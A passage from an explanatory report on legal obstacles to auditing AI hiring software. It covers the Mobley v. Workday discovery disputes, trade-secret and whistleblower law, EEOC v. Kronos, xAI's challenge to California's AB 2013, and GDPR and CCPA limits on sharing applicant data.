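Favro suggests that companies may be able to extend the approach to training data if lawyers direct the work. That seems much harder to justify, because vendors collect training data to build a product, which is a business purpose, and *Suboh* leaves raw data unprotected. Favro also describes a copyright case against OpenAI in which the court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because it was a business document, even though lawyers were apparently involved. A vendor that brought in a lawyer after building its training set would have a similar problem.

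### Who controls the applicants' data?

In a US lawsuit, a party must produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control". Beeler held in the same ruling that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. Her test for control was whether Workday had a legal right to get the data on demand.

The plaintiffs pointed out that the contract let Workday disclose customer data under a court order. Workday replied that its customers could legally refuse. Beeler agreed with Workday that the clause did not amount to control of the data. The plaintiffs' argument was also somewhat circular, because Workday could release the data only under a court order, and the court would issue one only if Workday already had a right to the data.

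The data are nevertheless on Workday's systems, and the rule lists possession separately from control. The plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn Beeler's ruling, and she told Workday to respond about possession. On 24 June 2026 she let the ruling stand, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to Houston Harbaugh. The accounts of the May ruling mention no decision on Workday's earlier argument about privacy laws, which Beeler did not need to decide once she had found that Workday lacked control.

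Workday said that the data belonged to its customers. The plaintiffs could still demand it from those employers, and by then they had subpoenaed some of them. Maatman and colleagues report that some of the subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday instead. Beeler encouraged the two sides to work together on a solution but did not impose one.

The rulings on privilege and control have a greater effect together than separately. Under Beeler's reasoning on privilege, the plaintiffs can still seek raw applicant data and run their own tests, but under her ruling on control, they must seek most of that data from employers, one at a time. Each employer can hire its own lawyers, raise its own objections and supply data in its own format. Even a successful subpoena to one employer might cover too few applicants for a reliable comparison.

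Employers also don't keep records forever. CDF Labor Law reminds them that federal and state rules require them to preserve application records, and that a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may be able to infer adverse impact if they fail to keep the relevant data. But an employer outside the lawsuit generally has no duty to keep records for that lawsuit until it receives a subpoena or expects to be sued. The plaintiffs' claims go back to September 2020, so some employers may have lawfully deleted their oldest records before anyone asked for them.

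### Did Workday have to produce its historical data?

One summary of the May 2026 ruling suggests that the plaintiffs did better than this. The news site PYMNTS summarised *Behind the Privilege Shield* (Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross, 2026) as saying that Workday "was required to produce the underlying historical data used in its bias audits".

The more detailed accounts contradict the summary. Maatman and colleagues, who cite the order page by page, report that Beeler denied the request for bias-testing data. Houston Harbaugh reports that the underlying data, the code and the results were all privileged. Favro and CDF Labor Law also describe a denial. The summary may have confused what a court could order with what Beeler ordered. Her reasoning does not make raw data privileged, so a court could order someone to produce it, but none of these accounts reports that she ordered Workday to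 do so.

Beeler did order Workday to produce its own workforce filings, which were its EEO-1 reports and its documents for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the agency that oversees fair employment by federal contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring, so she found the filings relevant to whether it knew about possible disparities. They are of limited use for testing the software, because EEO-1 reports leave out rejected applicants and Workday is only one of the thousands of organisations that use its products.

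In another ruling that June, Lin allowed the plaintiffs' claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. That may help the case continue, because those claims don't depend on Title VII, whose disparate-impact rules the Justice Department now disputes.

### The fight over class certification

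On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. They allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, relays a Reuters report that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024.

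The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current employees to identify desirable applicants. If so, the tools could learn to favor people who resemble those employees, as in the pymetrics models. Workday disputes the allegation. The training data and labels would show whether it is true, but more than three years after Mobley sued, the public still has only the two sides' statements.

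Workday replied on 10 November, opposing the larger classes and asking Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) describes both filings. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed tools and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If this is correct, an auditor would need separate training records for each tool, and one finding about "Workday's AI" would not cover all three.

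Workday also says there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age group. The administrator had checked only whether an applicant had named an employer that used the AI features. That check doesn't show whether a tool scored a particular application, and the employer's records are the most likely place to find out. Lin had planned for the two sides to get this information from employers, and she had required the plaintiffs to prove that the AI had not recommended them.

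On the age claim, Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Employers often have no record of an applicant's age, partly for legal reasons. The plaintiffs have the burden of proof, so Workday is entitled to point out this gap. But the gap doesn't show that the tools treat older applicants fairly, because nobody has tested this with the data in the case.

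Workday's comparison of the plaintiffs' applications is weak evidence about whether its tools are biased. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday says that the applicants were rejected or heard nothing in both groups. But people join a lawsuit about rejections because employers rejected them, so their experiences would probably look alike even if the tools were biased. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers, which are in the outcome logs.

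These are all arguments, and Lin has not ruled on them. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Was trade-secret law the shield?

Costa and colleagues predicted in 2020 that hiring-software companies would use the Defend Trade Secrets Act "as a shield to scrutiny" by the Justice Department and the public. The act is a 2016 federal law that lets owners sue over stolen trade secrets. At the time, the researchers knew of no lawsuits over algorithmic discrimination in hiring, and their example came from policing. When the New York Police Department decided to replace Palantir, a data-analysis company, with IBM, Palantir refused to give the department an unencrypted version of its analysis.

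*Mobley* gives little support to the prediction about the statute. According to the rulings and accounts of the filings, Workday relied on privilege, privacy, relevance, burden and its lack of control over the data. It also argued that releasing its customer list would harm its competitive position, which is close to a trade-secret argument, but none of these sources mentions the statute.

Workday may still have objected on trade-secret grounds elsewhere. The Clearinghouse reproduces docket entries only up to May 2024, before the main disputes over evidence, and the docket had reached 450 entries by November 2026. Lawyers also exchange many objections that they never file with the court.

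Workday may not have needed the secrecy argument, either. The case had a protective order by August 2025, so the two sides could already exchange confidential material. The same court's model order for cases involving trade secrets, *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, is written on the assumption that companies will produce such material, and it limits what the other side may do with it. A vendor that objected only because its records were secret would probably have received an order like this one, whereas objections based on privilege and lack of control allowed Workday to withhold the records altogether.

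The prediction may be more accurate outside the courts. A vendor can refuse a researcher's request by calling its model proprietary, without citing any law, and no judge will examine the claim. These refusals leave no public record, so nobody can count how often trade secrecy is the real reason.

Costa and colleagues wanted Congress and the EEOC to extend trade-secret and employment rules to require employers to publish reports on their algorithms. The public could learn things from these reports that it can't learn now. But changing trade-secret law alone would not have given Mobley's lawyers the bias tests or the applicant data, because Workday withheld them on other grounds.

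## What does trade-secret law protect, and when must a secret be disclosed?

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets companies sue people who steal or leak their secrets, but it does not give them a general right to withhold those secrets from a court or a regulator. A vendor may therefore have to show its training data to an opponent's expert even if the data are a trade secret.

Congress made stealing trade secrets a federal crime in 1996. Companies that wanted to sue over a theft still relied mainly on state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* explains. The 2016 act let them sue under federal law as well.

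### The legal definition

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a trade secret can be almost any business, scientific or technical information, including "compilations", methods and codes, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, divides the rest of the definition into three conditions:

- The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.
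- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- The information has actual or potential economic value because it is secret.

The first condition used to depend on what "the public" knew, but since 2016 it has depended on what is known to people who could profit from the information. If a vendor scores interviews with a guide from a standard psychology textbook, the guide isn't a trade secret, because rival vendors have heard of it even though few applicants have.

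The three conditions don't depend on whether the information is accurate or fair, so a training set full of biased labels can meet them as easily as a good one.

### Misappropriation and its remedies

Misappropriation means wrongly acquiring, using or disclosing a trade secret. It includes acquiring a secret with reason to know that someone obtained it by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy. It also includes using or disclosing a secret without consent, with reason to know that it came from someone who had a duty to keep it secret. Developing the same information independently is lawful, and so is reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions.

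Suppose an engineer copies a vendor's 100,000 rated interviews and takes them to a competitor. The engineer has broken a duty of secrecy, and the competitor is also liable if it has reason to know where the ratings came from. But if the competitor pays its own psychologists to rate interviews and ends up with similar data, it has done nothing wrong.

Hiring a rival's employees isn't enough to show misappropriation. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing *Mobley*, dismissed a suit that Elon Musk's xAI had brought against OpenAI after eight xAI employees moved there. She reasoned that asking new hires about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

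An owner who wins can get damages and an injunction, a court order to stop using or disclosing the secret. If the vendor in the interview example lost $1 million in sales and the competitor saved a further $500,000 in rating costs, the court could award $1.5 million. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court could add up to twice that amount, for a total of as much as $4.5 million, plus legal fees. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft or should have discovered it.

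The same rules apply to a researcher or journalist who receives a leaked training set. The act contains no exception for publishing a secret in the public interest. The First Amendment may protect a journalist who publishes a leaked secret, but the employee who leaked it has a much weaker defence.

### Immunity for reporting a suspected violation

The act does protect some whistleblowers. Under the U.S. Code, individuals are immune from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include secrets in court filings made under seal, which the public cannot read. The law firm Troutman quotes Congress as aiming to prevent companies from threatening lawsuits to "bully whistleblowers or other litigants".

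A data scientist who suspects that her employer's model illegally rejects older applicants could therefore take the labels and test results to the EEOC, a state civil-rights agency or her own lawyer. The state agency may be more useful now that the EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact. But the immunity would not cover her if she gave the same files to a university researcher. It also would not have covered the people who told Reuters about Amazon's résumé screener, if what they disclosed was a trade secret.

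The immunity also does not excuse breaking into a computer system to get the records. Its text covers liability under trade-secret law but does not mention claims for breach of contract. Employers must describe the immunity, or refer to a policy that does, in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves out this notice cannot collect extra damages or legal fees under the act from the person who signed. Because of the immunity, an individual auditor who signs a vendor's confidentiality agreement can still report a suspected violation to an official.

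Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 Pennsylvania case that also began as a discrimination suit. A dismissed manager sued her former employer, which responded by accusing her of disclosing its trade secrets to her lawyer. The court found that the immunity covered the disclosure, which she had made under a court order. The case therefore does not show how judges would treat an employee who copies files on her own initiative.

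### State law and the EU directive

State law applies nearly the same test as federal law. Graves and Katyal (2021) note in *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* that New York was the only state that had not adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that resembles the federal act. The federal act leaves state remedies in place, so an owner can sue under both state and federal law.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has the same three basic conditions: secrecy, commercial value because of that secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. It expressly leaves in force any EU or national rule that requires companies, in the public interest, to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities.

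The directive gives whistleblowers wider protection than the US act. It covers people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest, and it doesn't require them to disclose only to officials or lawyers. It also protects freedom of expression, including that of the media. An employee in the EU who gave a newspaper evidence of illegal discrimination would therefore have a defence that the US immunity does not provide, although a court would have to decide whether her purpose qualified.

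### Which hiring records qualify?

A single applicant's résumé is a weak candidate for trade-secret protection because the applicant knows what is in it and has probably sent it to other employers. Privacy law may protect it, but for the applicant's benefit rather than the vendor's. The case for protecting her score and the employer's decision is stronger because rivals do not know them, but the vendor may not own them. The act defines the owner as whoever has rightful title to the secret or a licence in it, and under contracts like Workday's, the customer owns its applicants' data.

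The vendor's strongest claim is to its compiled dataset. The act lists compilations among the kinds of information that can qualify as trade secrets, and a large collection of applications linked to outcomes can have value that no single record has. A competitor could use it to train a rival model without paying to collect the data. The claim is weaker if the vendor gathered the records from public sources that others could easily use, or shared them without requiring confidentiality.

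Many facts an auditor needs about a dataset are less sensitive than the dataset itself. A competitor could not rebuild the records from a count of how many came from people over 60. The vendor might still object that such counts reveal which populations it serves. This objection would be more convincing for a specialist product trained on one industry's applicants than for a general résumé screener.

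The strength of a vendor's claim to secrecy over labels largely depends on whether the auditor wants to know what kind of label the vendor used or wants every label in the file. If the vendor tells customers that its model predicts "advanced to interview," that fact is hard to defend as a secret. The vendor has a stronger claim over thousands of individual ratings by paid psychologists, because they are expensive to produce and a competitor could train on them immediately.

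Labelling criteria can be valuable too. A vendor might spend years finding out which interview answers predict good sales results, and the resulting scoring guide could meet all three conditions. But if the label is "hired", the criterion is obvious. The act covers unwritten information, but someone has to be able to identify it, and a vendor would struggle to do that if recruiters relied on unwritten personal judgement.

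Bias-test results are the most disputed. The vendor can argue that a competitor would profit from them, either by copying a successful correction or by showing a bad impact ratio to the vendor's customers. The argument about copying is reasonable for test code and for records of which corrections worked. The argument about customers depends on treating embarrassment as a form of economic value, which Graves and Katyal object to. In their view, companies increasingly equate protecting their reputation with owning intellectual property. A competitor could learn almost nothing about how to build a model from an impact ratio alone, so the objection seems right for the ratio, even if the method behind it deserves protection.

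### Protective orders

A court can order a party to disclose evidence even if it is a trade secret. The Supreme Court observed in *Federal Open Market Committee v. Merrill* (1979) that trade secrets have no absolute privilege. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge who finds good cause can forbid the disclosure of a trade secret or set conditions on how it is disclosed.

The company must usually show first that the information is secret and that disclosing it would harm the company. The other side must then show that the information is relevant and needed. For instance, an applicant's expert who has found a disparity could argue that only the training labels will show whether the model predicts job performance or recruiters' past choices. The judge weighs the harm against the need and, in most cases, orders disclosure under restrictions.

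Courts can severely restrict access to disclosed secrets. Under the model order that the Northern District of California publishes for trade-secret cases, a company can mark its most sensitive material so that the opposing party's outside lawyers and approved experts may see it but the party itself generally may not. Experts inspect source code on a secured computer without internet access and may print only limited parts of it.

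In cases brought under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner of an alleged secret must have the chance to file a sealed explanation of why it should stay confidential before a judge decides whether to order its disclosure. The act does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by federal, state or local government bodies, so a regulator that uses its legal powers to obtain a vendor's records does not violate it.

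A protective order does more to protect a vendor's secrets than to inform the public. An expert witness can use the vendor's training data to testify, but normally can't publish the data or reuse them in another case. Another applicant who sues the same vendor may therefore have to request the same records.

### EEOC v. Kronos

The dispute between the EEOC and Kronos shows how one court handled a vendor's secrets when a regulator wanted them. Vicky Sandy, who had hearing and speech impairments, applied in 2007 to be a cashier, bagger and stocker at a Kroger supermarket in West Virginia. She took a Kronos personality test, rating how strongly she agreed with fifty statements such as "You are always cheerful", and scored 40%. According to the Third Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (2010), the report on her results described her as less likely to "listen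 carefully, understand and remember". Kroger did not hire her and admitted relying partly on the test.

Sandy complained to the EEOC that Kroger had discriminated against her because of her disability. US disability law forbids tests that tend to screen out disabled people unless the tests are job-related and consistent with business necessity. To apply that rule, the EEOC wanted the validation studies, which check whether scores predict job performance. Kroger did not supply them, so in March 2008 the agency subpoenaed Kronos.

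The EEOC later widened its demand to cover Kroger's use of the test nationwide, and then to cover race, because it had found an article, co-written by a Kronos employee, suggesting that minority applicants scored lower. Kronos objected that much of the material was irrelevant and that the agency wanted its trade secrets without adequate protection. The EEOC went to court in March 2009.

The trial judge called the subpoena's scope "breathtaking" and narrowed it sharply. The appeals court reversed most of his limits in 2010. He set new ones in 2011, and the appeals court reversed those too.

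| What the EEOC wanted | What the trial court allowed | What the Third Circuit decided |
|---|---|---|
| Kroger's use of the tests, for all jobs, places and dates | Three jobs in West Virginia over 17 months | Removed these limits in 2010 |
| Validation studies of the tests Kroger bought | In 2009, only studies done specifically for Kroger. In 2011, also other customers' studies that Kronos had relied on for Kroger's test, but only information about disability | Removed the 2009 limit in 2010 and the new ones in 2012 |
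| User's manuals and instructions | Only those Kronos had given to Kroger | Removed this limit in 2010 |
| Analyses of the tests' impact on disabled people | Only those specifically about Kroger | Removed this limit in 2010 |
| Analyses of the tests' impact by race | None | Agreed with the trial court in 2010 |

The appeals court reasoned mainly that the EEOC may see anything that "might cast light on" the complaint. A study done for another customer could show whether the test screened out disabled people or predicted good work, even if Kroger had never seen the study. But the court called the demand for race data a "fishing expedition", because Sandy was a white woman who had complained only about disability. The EEOC could have opened a separate investigation into race on its own initiative.

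The confidentiality terms took longer to settle. In 2009 the trial judge adopted nearly all of Kronos's proposed order, which barred the EEOC from using the material in any other investigation and required it to return the documents and destroy its own notes when it had finished. The Third Circuit threw out the order because the judge had not explained it. It said he had to apply a "good cause" test, which weighs the company's harm and applicants' privacy against the public interest, fairness between the parties and the purpose of the request. Kronos had to point to a specific, serious injury rather than make general claims of harm.

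The judge then issued a revised order, which the Third Circuit reviewed in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Kronos Incorporated* (2012). The EEOC argued that it needed no order, because federal law already forbids its staff to reveal trade secrets or publicise evidence from an investigation before proceedings begin. Kronos replied that even an accidental leak would make its tests useless to its customers and help its competitors. The court agreed with Kronos that an order could be justified. It thought an additional promise not to disclose the information would do the EEOC little harm, since the agency said it could not disclose it anyway.

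But the court would not let Kronos decide what the government could do with the material. The revised order would have let the company block freedom-of-information requests simply by objecting, and would have treated every document Kronos produced as confidential, even those the company had already published. The court removed that provision and asked the judge to confine any replacement to material that needed protection, such as actual trade secrets. It also removed the limits on using the evidence in other investigations. The EEOC had already agreed not to show the material to Sandy during its investigation.

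The last issue was cost. Kronos had estimated that it held more than 11 million relevant documents and that producing them would cost between $656,184 and $1,161,119. It estimated $75,000 for the narrower 2011 version, and the trial judge split that equally between the two sides. The Third Circuit told him to reconsider the split based on actual evidence of the cost, and to consider that a company outside the dispute should not have to pay as much as one accused of discrimination.

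In November 2012 the Third Circuit amended a few sentences of its opinion to clarify that the EEOC was investigating whether it had reasonable cause to believe Kroger had broken the law. The agency did not have to prove discrimination before it could see the evidence.

*Kronos* is strong evidence that trade secrecy alone does not stop a regulator, though the two sides were still arguing over the subpoena's terms more than four years after the EEOC issued it. Neither appeal mentions attorney-client privilege, which kept Workday's bias tests from the *Mobley* plaintiffs. The EEOC won access because it had a complaint and the legal power to demand documents, both of which a university researcher asking Kronos for the same studies would have lacked.

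### Can a disclosure law take a company's property?

Companies can also challenge a disclosure law itself under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can extend to trade secrets.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to get permission to sell pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of the data and consider it when other companies applied. The court's decision depended mainly on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

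- **Before October 1972:** the law gave no assurance of confidentiality, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected any. Disclosure was not a taking.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978:** the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to keep them confidential. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From October 1978:** the law told companies in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell, so there was no taking.

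Even for the middle period, Monsanto could not block disclosure. It had to seek compensation afterwards.

By this reasoning, a government would be on safer ground if it announced that vendors must publish their labelling criteria to sell hiring software in future than if it published files they had already handed over under a promise of secrecy. But the Supreme Court narrowed the idea of an exchange in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. It held that selling produce is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. Vendors would probably argue that hiring software is more like raisins. A state could answer that it regulates hiring software because the software can discriminate, and that having to publish a summary is a much smaller loss than having to give up part of a crop.

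### xAI's challenge to California's law

A case about California's AB 2013, now before a federal appeals court, could clarify how much detail a disclosure law may demand. The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train generative AI, which produces text, images and similar material. According to JD Supra's *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense*, developers must disclose, among other things, when they collected the data, how they modified it and whether it includes personal information. If the data is labeled, they must also disclose the types of labels.

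The law covers systems that are publicly available to Californians. It would probably not apply to a résumé ranker that only produces scores and is sold only to employers. It could cover a general language model that an employer uses to screen résumés, but the summary would describe the model's training data, not the employer's instructions.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. The Institute for Law & AI explains that xAI makes two arguments about property: that the law directly appropriates its trade secrets, and that it imposes unjustified conditions that destroy much of their value. The company also argues that the law is too vague and violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information.

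Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI had the right to sue, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But xAI had to show that the information the law would make it publish was a trade secret. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal wrote that xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made this difficult.

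According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, the judge accepted that training data can be a trade secret but found that xAI had not shown that its data or methods were more sensitive than its competitors'. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that two of those competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already posted summaries without suing. Their compliance weakens xAI's argument but does not settle the question, since a company could comply with vague summaries or decide that suing would cost more than the secrets were worth.

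The ruling was closer than some headlines suggested. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes Bernal as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but to suspend a law before trial, a company normally has to show that it will probably win. xAI could still bring more specific evidence. It also has a timing argument similar to Monsanto's, because AB 2013 covers systems released since 2022 and developers assembled some of the data before the law existed.

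xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California defends the law as ordinary regulation of commercial speech, comparable to other factual information that businesses must give consumers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the state. Its brief, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions about AI systems that large companies control.

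A win for California would not automatically justify a law making vendors publish their training records, because AB 2013 requires only a summary, which reveals much less than thousands of labelled applications. If xAI wins, legislators might come to prefer confidential inspection by a regulator, because the takings argument is strongest when disclosure destroys the secret.

### The case for secrecy

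The usual argument for trade-secret law is that companies invest less in information if rivals can copy it for free. Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan criticize how companies use secrecy, but they accept this argument in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (2025). Software patents have become harder to get, and copyright protects the text of a program but not the way it works. An algorithm that cost millions of dollars to develop may therefore have no reliable protection except secrecy.

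The argument applies to training data too. In a motion described in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI said that developers spend significant time and money finding high-quality data. A hiring vendor may also have to pay experts to label it. If the vendor had to publish the data, a competitor could build a similar product without those costs and sell it for less. Vendors might then collect less data, or rely on cheap labels such as past hiring decisions, which are more likely to reflect recruiters' biases.

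Disclosure could also let applicants cheat. An employers' brief from the *Kronos* case, posted on a U.S. Chamber of Commerce web page, argued that public disclosure of a validated test "would destroy its validity and commercial value". Applicants who bought or found the high-scoring answers could give them whether or not they were true, and so gain an advantage over those who answered honestly.

This is a good reason to keep test questions and scoring keys from the public, at least while employers are using them. It is a much weaker reason to hide group-level counts of training records or impact ratios, which would not help anyone choose an answer. The strength of the reason also depends on what the test measures. Applicants who know that a bookkeeping test covers double-entry accounts will mainly be prompted to learn them, which is less of a problem than applicants pretending to be cheerful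 on a personality test. None of this prevents an expert from seeing the scoring key in confidence.

### Why critics think secrecy reaches too far

Graves and Katyal accept that trade secrets deserve protection against competitors, but they object that companies now use the same label to conceal information from everyone, a shift they describe as one from secrecy to "seclusion". In one of their examples, companies gave the US Labor Department total figures on worker injuries, then called the figures confidential when journalists requested them. They argue that the public interest in disclosure often grows stronger as a claim has less to do with competition between businesses.

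Jamillah Bowman Williams makes a similar argument about employment in *Diversity as a Trade Secret* (2019). She describes companies that claimed trade-secret protection for figures on the race and sex of their workforces and for their plans to recruit more diverse staff. IBM, for example, sued its former head of diversity when she left for Microsoft in 2018. A detailed recruiting plan could plausibly help a competitor, but it is much harder to see how a competitor would use a count of employees by race, except to embarrass the company or hire from it. Such a count can also be important evidence of discrimination.

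CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects that xAI claims trade-secret protection for personal and copyrighted material it obtained from other people. Hiring vendors are in a similar position, since applicants supplied the résumés. But the law protects compilations because assembling them takes work, and a vendor can own a valuable dataset even if it wrote none of the contents. The objection is stronger when an applicant wants to see only her own record.

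Buccafusco and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Ideally, the law would protect useful secrets and expose harmful ones, but a judge often can't tell which is which until someone has examined the information. Wide disclosure would allow a proper examination but destroy the secret, even if it turned out to be harmless.

Suppose two vendors each spend $3 million on training data, but only one vendor's labels undervalue older applicants. Both datasets are secret, well guarded and valuable to competitors, so both are trade secrets. The legal conditions concern what the information is worth to its owner, and biased data may be worth just as much as unbiased data.

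Charging for secrecy would not show which of the two vendors has the biased labels either. If each had to pay $100,000 a year to keep its data confidential, the vendor with the biased labels would have at least as much reason to pay, because disclosure could also lead to lawsuits. Buccafusco and colleagues therefore doubt that any general rule will work and favour separate limits for particular settings.

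A court or regulator could examine a trade secret confidentially without destroying it. Buccafusco and colleagues agree that trade-secret law allows this, but they doubt that judges and agencies have the resources to do it well. Their doubt seems justified, given the 11 million documents in *Kronos*. An agency would need people who could decide which records mattered and analyse them, and a confidentiality order would prevent most outsiders from checking the agency's work.

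The problem may be less severe in hiring than in cases such as fracking chemicals, because an impact ratio can reveal part of the harm without disclosing the secret. A court could order confidential inspection of the labels based on a large disparity, without first deciding whether the secret was harmful. This approach would miss biased models whose results the vendor has adjusted to pass the four-fifths rule.

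## How does privacy law limit what an auditor can see and measure?

Privacy law protects applicants, so vendors can't waive it as they can waive their own trade secret rights. It restricts who may see applicants' files and discourages companies from recording race, disability and other characteristics that an auditor needs to measure discrimination. Many of its rules allow data sharing under certain conditions, but companies sometimes treat them as outright bans.

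### Applicant files without names

Besides addresses and health details, an application reveals that someone is looking for work. Some applicants haven't told their current employer and could lose their job if the information leaked.

Removing names from records can still leave people identifiable. Suppose a record describes a claims handler who qualified as a nurse in 2012 and left a particular insurer in Leeds in March 2021. Perhaps only one person fits, and a former colleague could recognise her and learn that she scored 41 and was rejected. Strangers could search online profiles for the same career history. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, describes hiring tools built on information scraped from millions of profiles on job-networking sites and social media. The ICO audited providers of these tools, with their agreement, in 2023 and 2024.

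Data are pseudonymised if a code has replaced the name but someone could still work out who the person is. The ICO reminded providers that such data remain subject to data-protection law. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that pseudonymised data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The ruling could help an auditor who doesn't have the key to the codes, but a detailed career history can identify someone without a key.

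### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies throughout the EU, and the UK has kept a version with very similar principles. The GDPR's main duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data.

A company acting as controller needs a legal basis for sharing applicants' files. It doesn't always need every applicant's consent, because it may be able to rely on its own or the auditor's "legitimate interests" if the applicants' interests do not outweigh them. But a legal basis only permits sharing, so the company can still refuse.

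Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company can't reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. Scientific research and statistics count as compatible purposes, given suitable safeguards. The ICO found that most of the providers had reused candidates' data to train, test and maintain their tools, and many couldn't show that this was compatible with the original purpose. A vendor that uses applications to improve its product has a weak case for saying that purpose limitation stops it from using them to check the product for discrimination.

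The GDPR's data minimisation rule limits personal data to what the purpose requires. A vendor could rely on this rule to remove addresses from an auditor's copy of the data, or to supply only a sample. But Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) point out in *Access Denied* that the GDPR also requires the data to be "adequate". They argue that a company should not reduce the data so far that the audit becomes unreliable.

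Storage limitation can leave an auditor with nothing to inspect. Employers usually told the providers the ICO audited to keep candidates' data for one or two years after a vacancy closed. The ICO also advised providers to delete training and testing data once they no longer needed them. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so a company could keep some records longer if it showed it needed them to check for bias or defend a legal claim.

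The strictest rules cover "special categories" of data, including race, ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. To use this data, a company needs a legal basis and a further justification, such as explicit consent or the need to defend a legal claim. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European auditor should face fewer legal obstacles when testing for sex or age bias.

Vendors may say that these decisions belong to their customers. The ICO found several vendors that had wrongly classified themselves as processors instead of controllers. Most of them had trained one central model on data from all their customers, and the ICO considers a vendor the controller for that use. The vendor would then have to decide for itself whether privacy law allowed it to share the training data, though its contracts might still forbid sharing.

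### Job applicants in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered job applicants since January 2023. It applies to businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as annual revenue above roughly $25 million. These businesses must tell applicants what data they collect and why, and limit its use to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Applicants can also opt out of the sale of their data.

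Unlike the GDPR, the act doesn't require a legal basis for each use. A business can generally give data to a hired auditor under a contract that restricts what the auditor does with it. The act also doesn't stop a business from obeying a court order or subpoena, or from defending a legal claim. The act doesn't cover group totals if nobody can link them to a person, so a California employer can't plausibly cite it to withhold an impact ratio for large groups.

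### Prohibition, caution or pretext?

Van Loo (2022) argues in *Privacy Pretexts* that companies increasingly use privacy to avoid competition and accountability. In one example, financial institutions under investigation withheld files from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, saying they had to protect sensitive customer data. Applicants' data are sensitive too, so when a company cites privacy, it helps to consider what the auditor has asked for.

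| Request | Usual position under privacy law |
|---|---|
| Totals of applicants and selections in large groups | Little or no restriction, because the totals identify nobody |
| Coded records for a hired auditor | Lawful with a contract and safeguards; special-category data need a further justification in the EU |
| Coded records for an independent researcher | Often possible, but the company must be able to justify sharing them |
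| Records demanded by a court or regulator with authority over the company | Disclosure generally allowed, sometimes with redactions or a confidentiality order |
| Publication of full applications | Normally unlawful in the EU without the applicants' consent |

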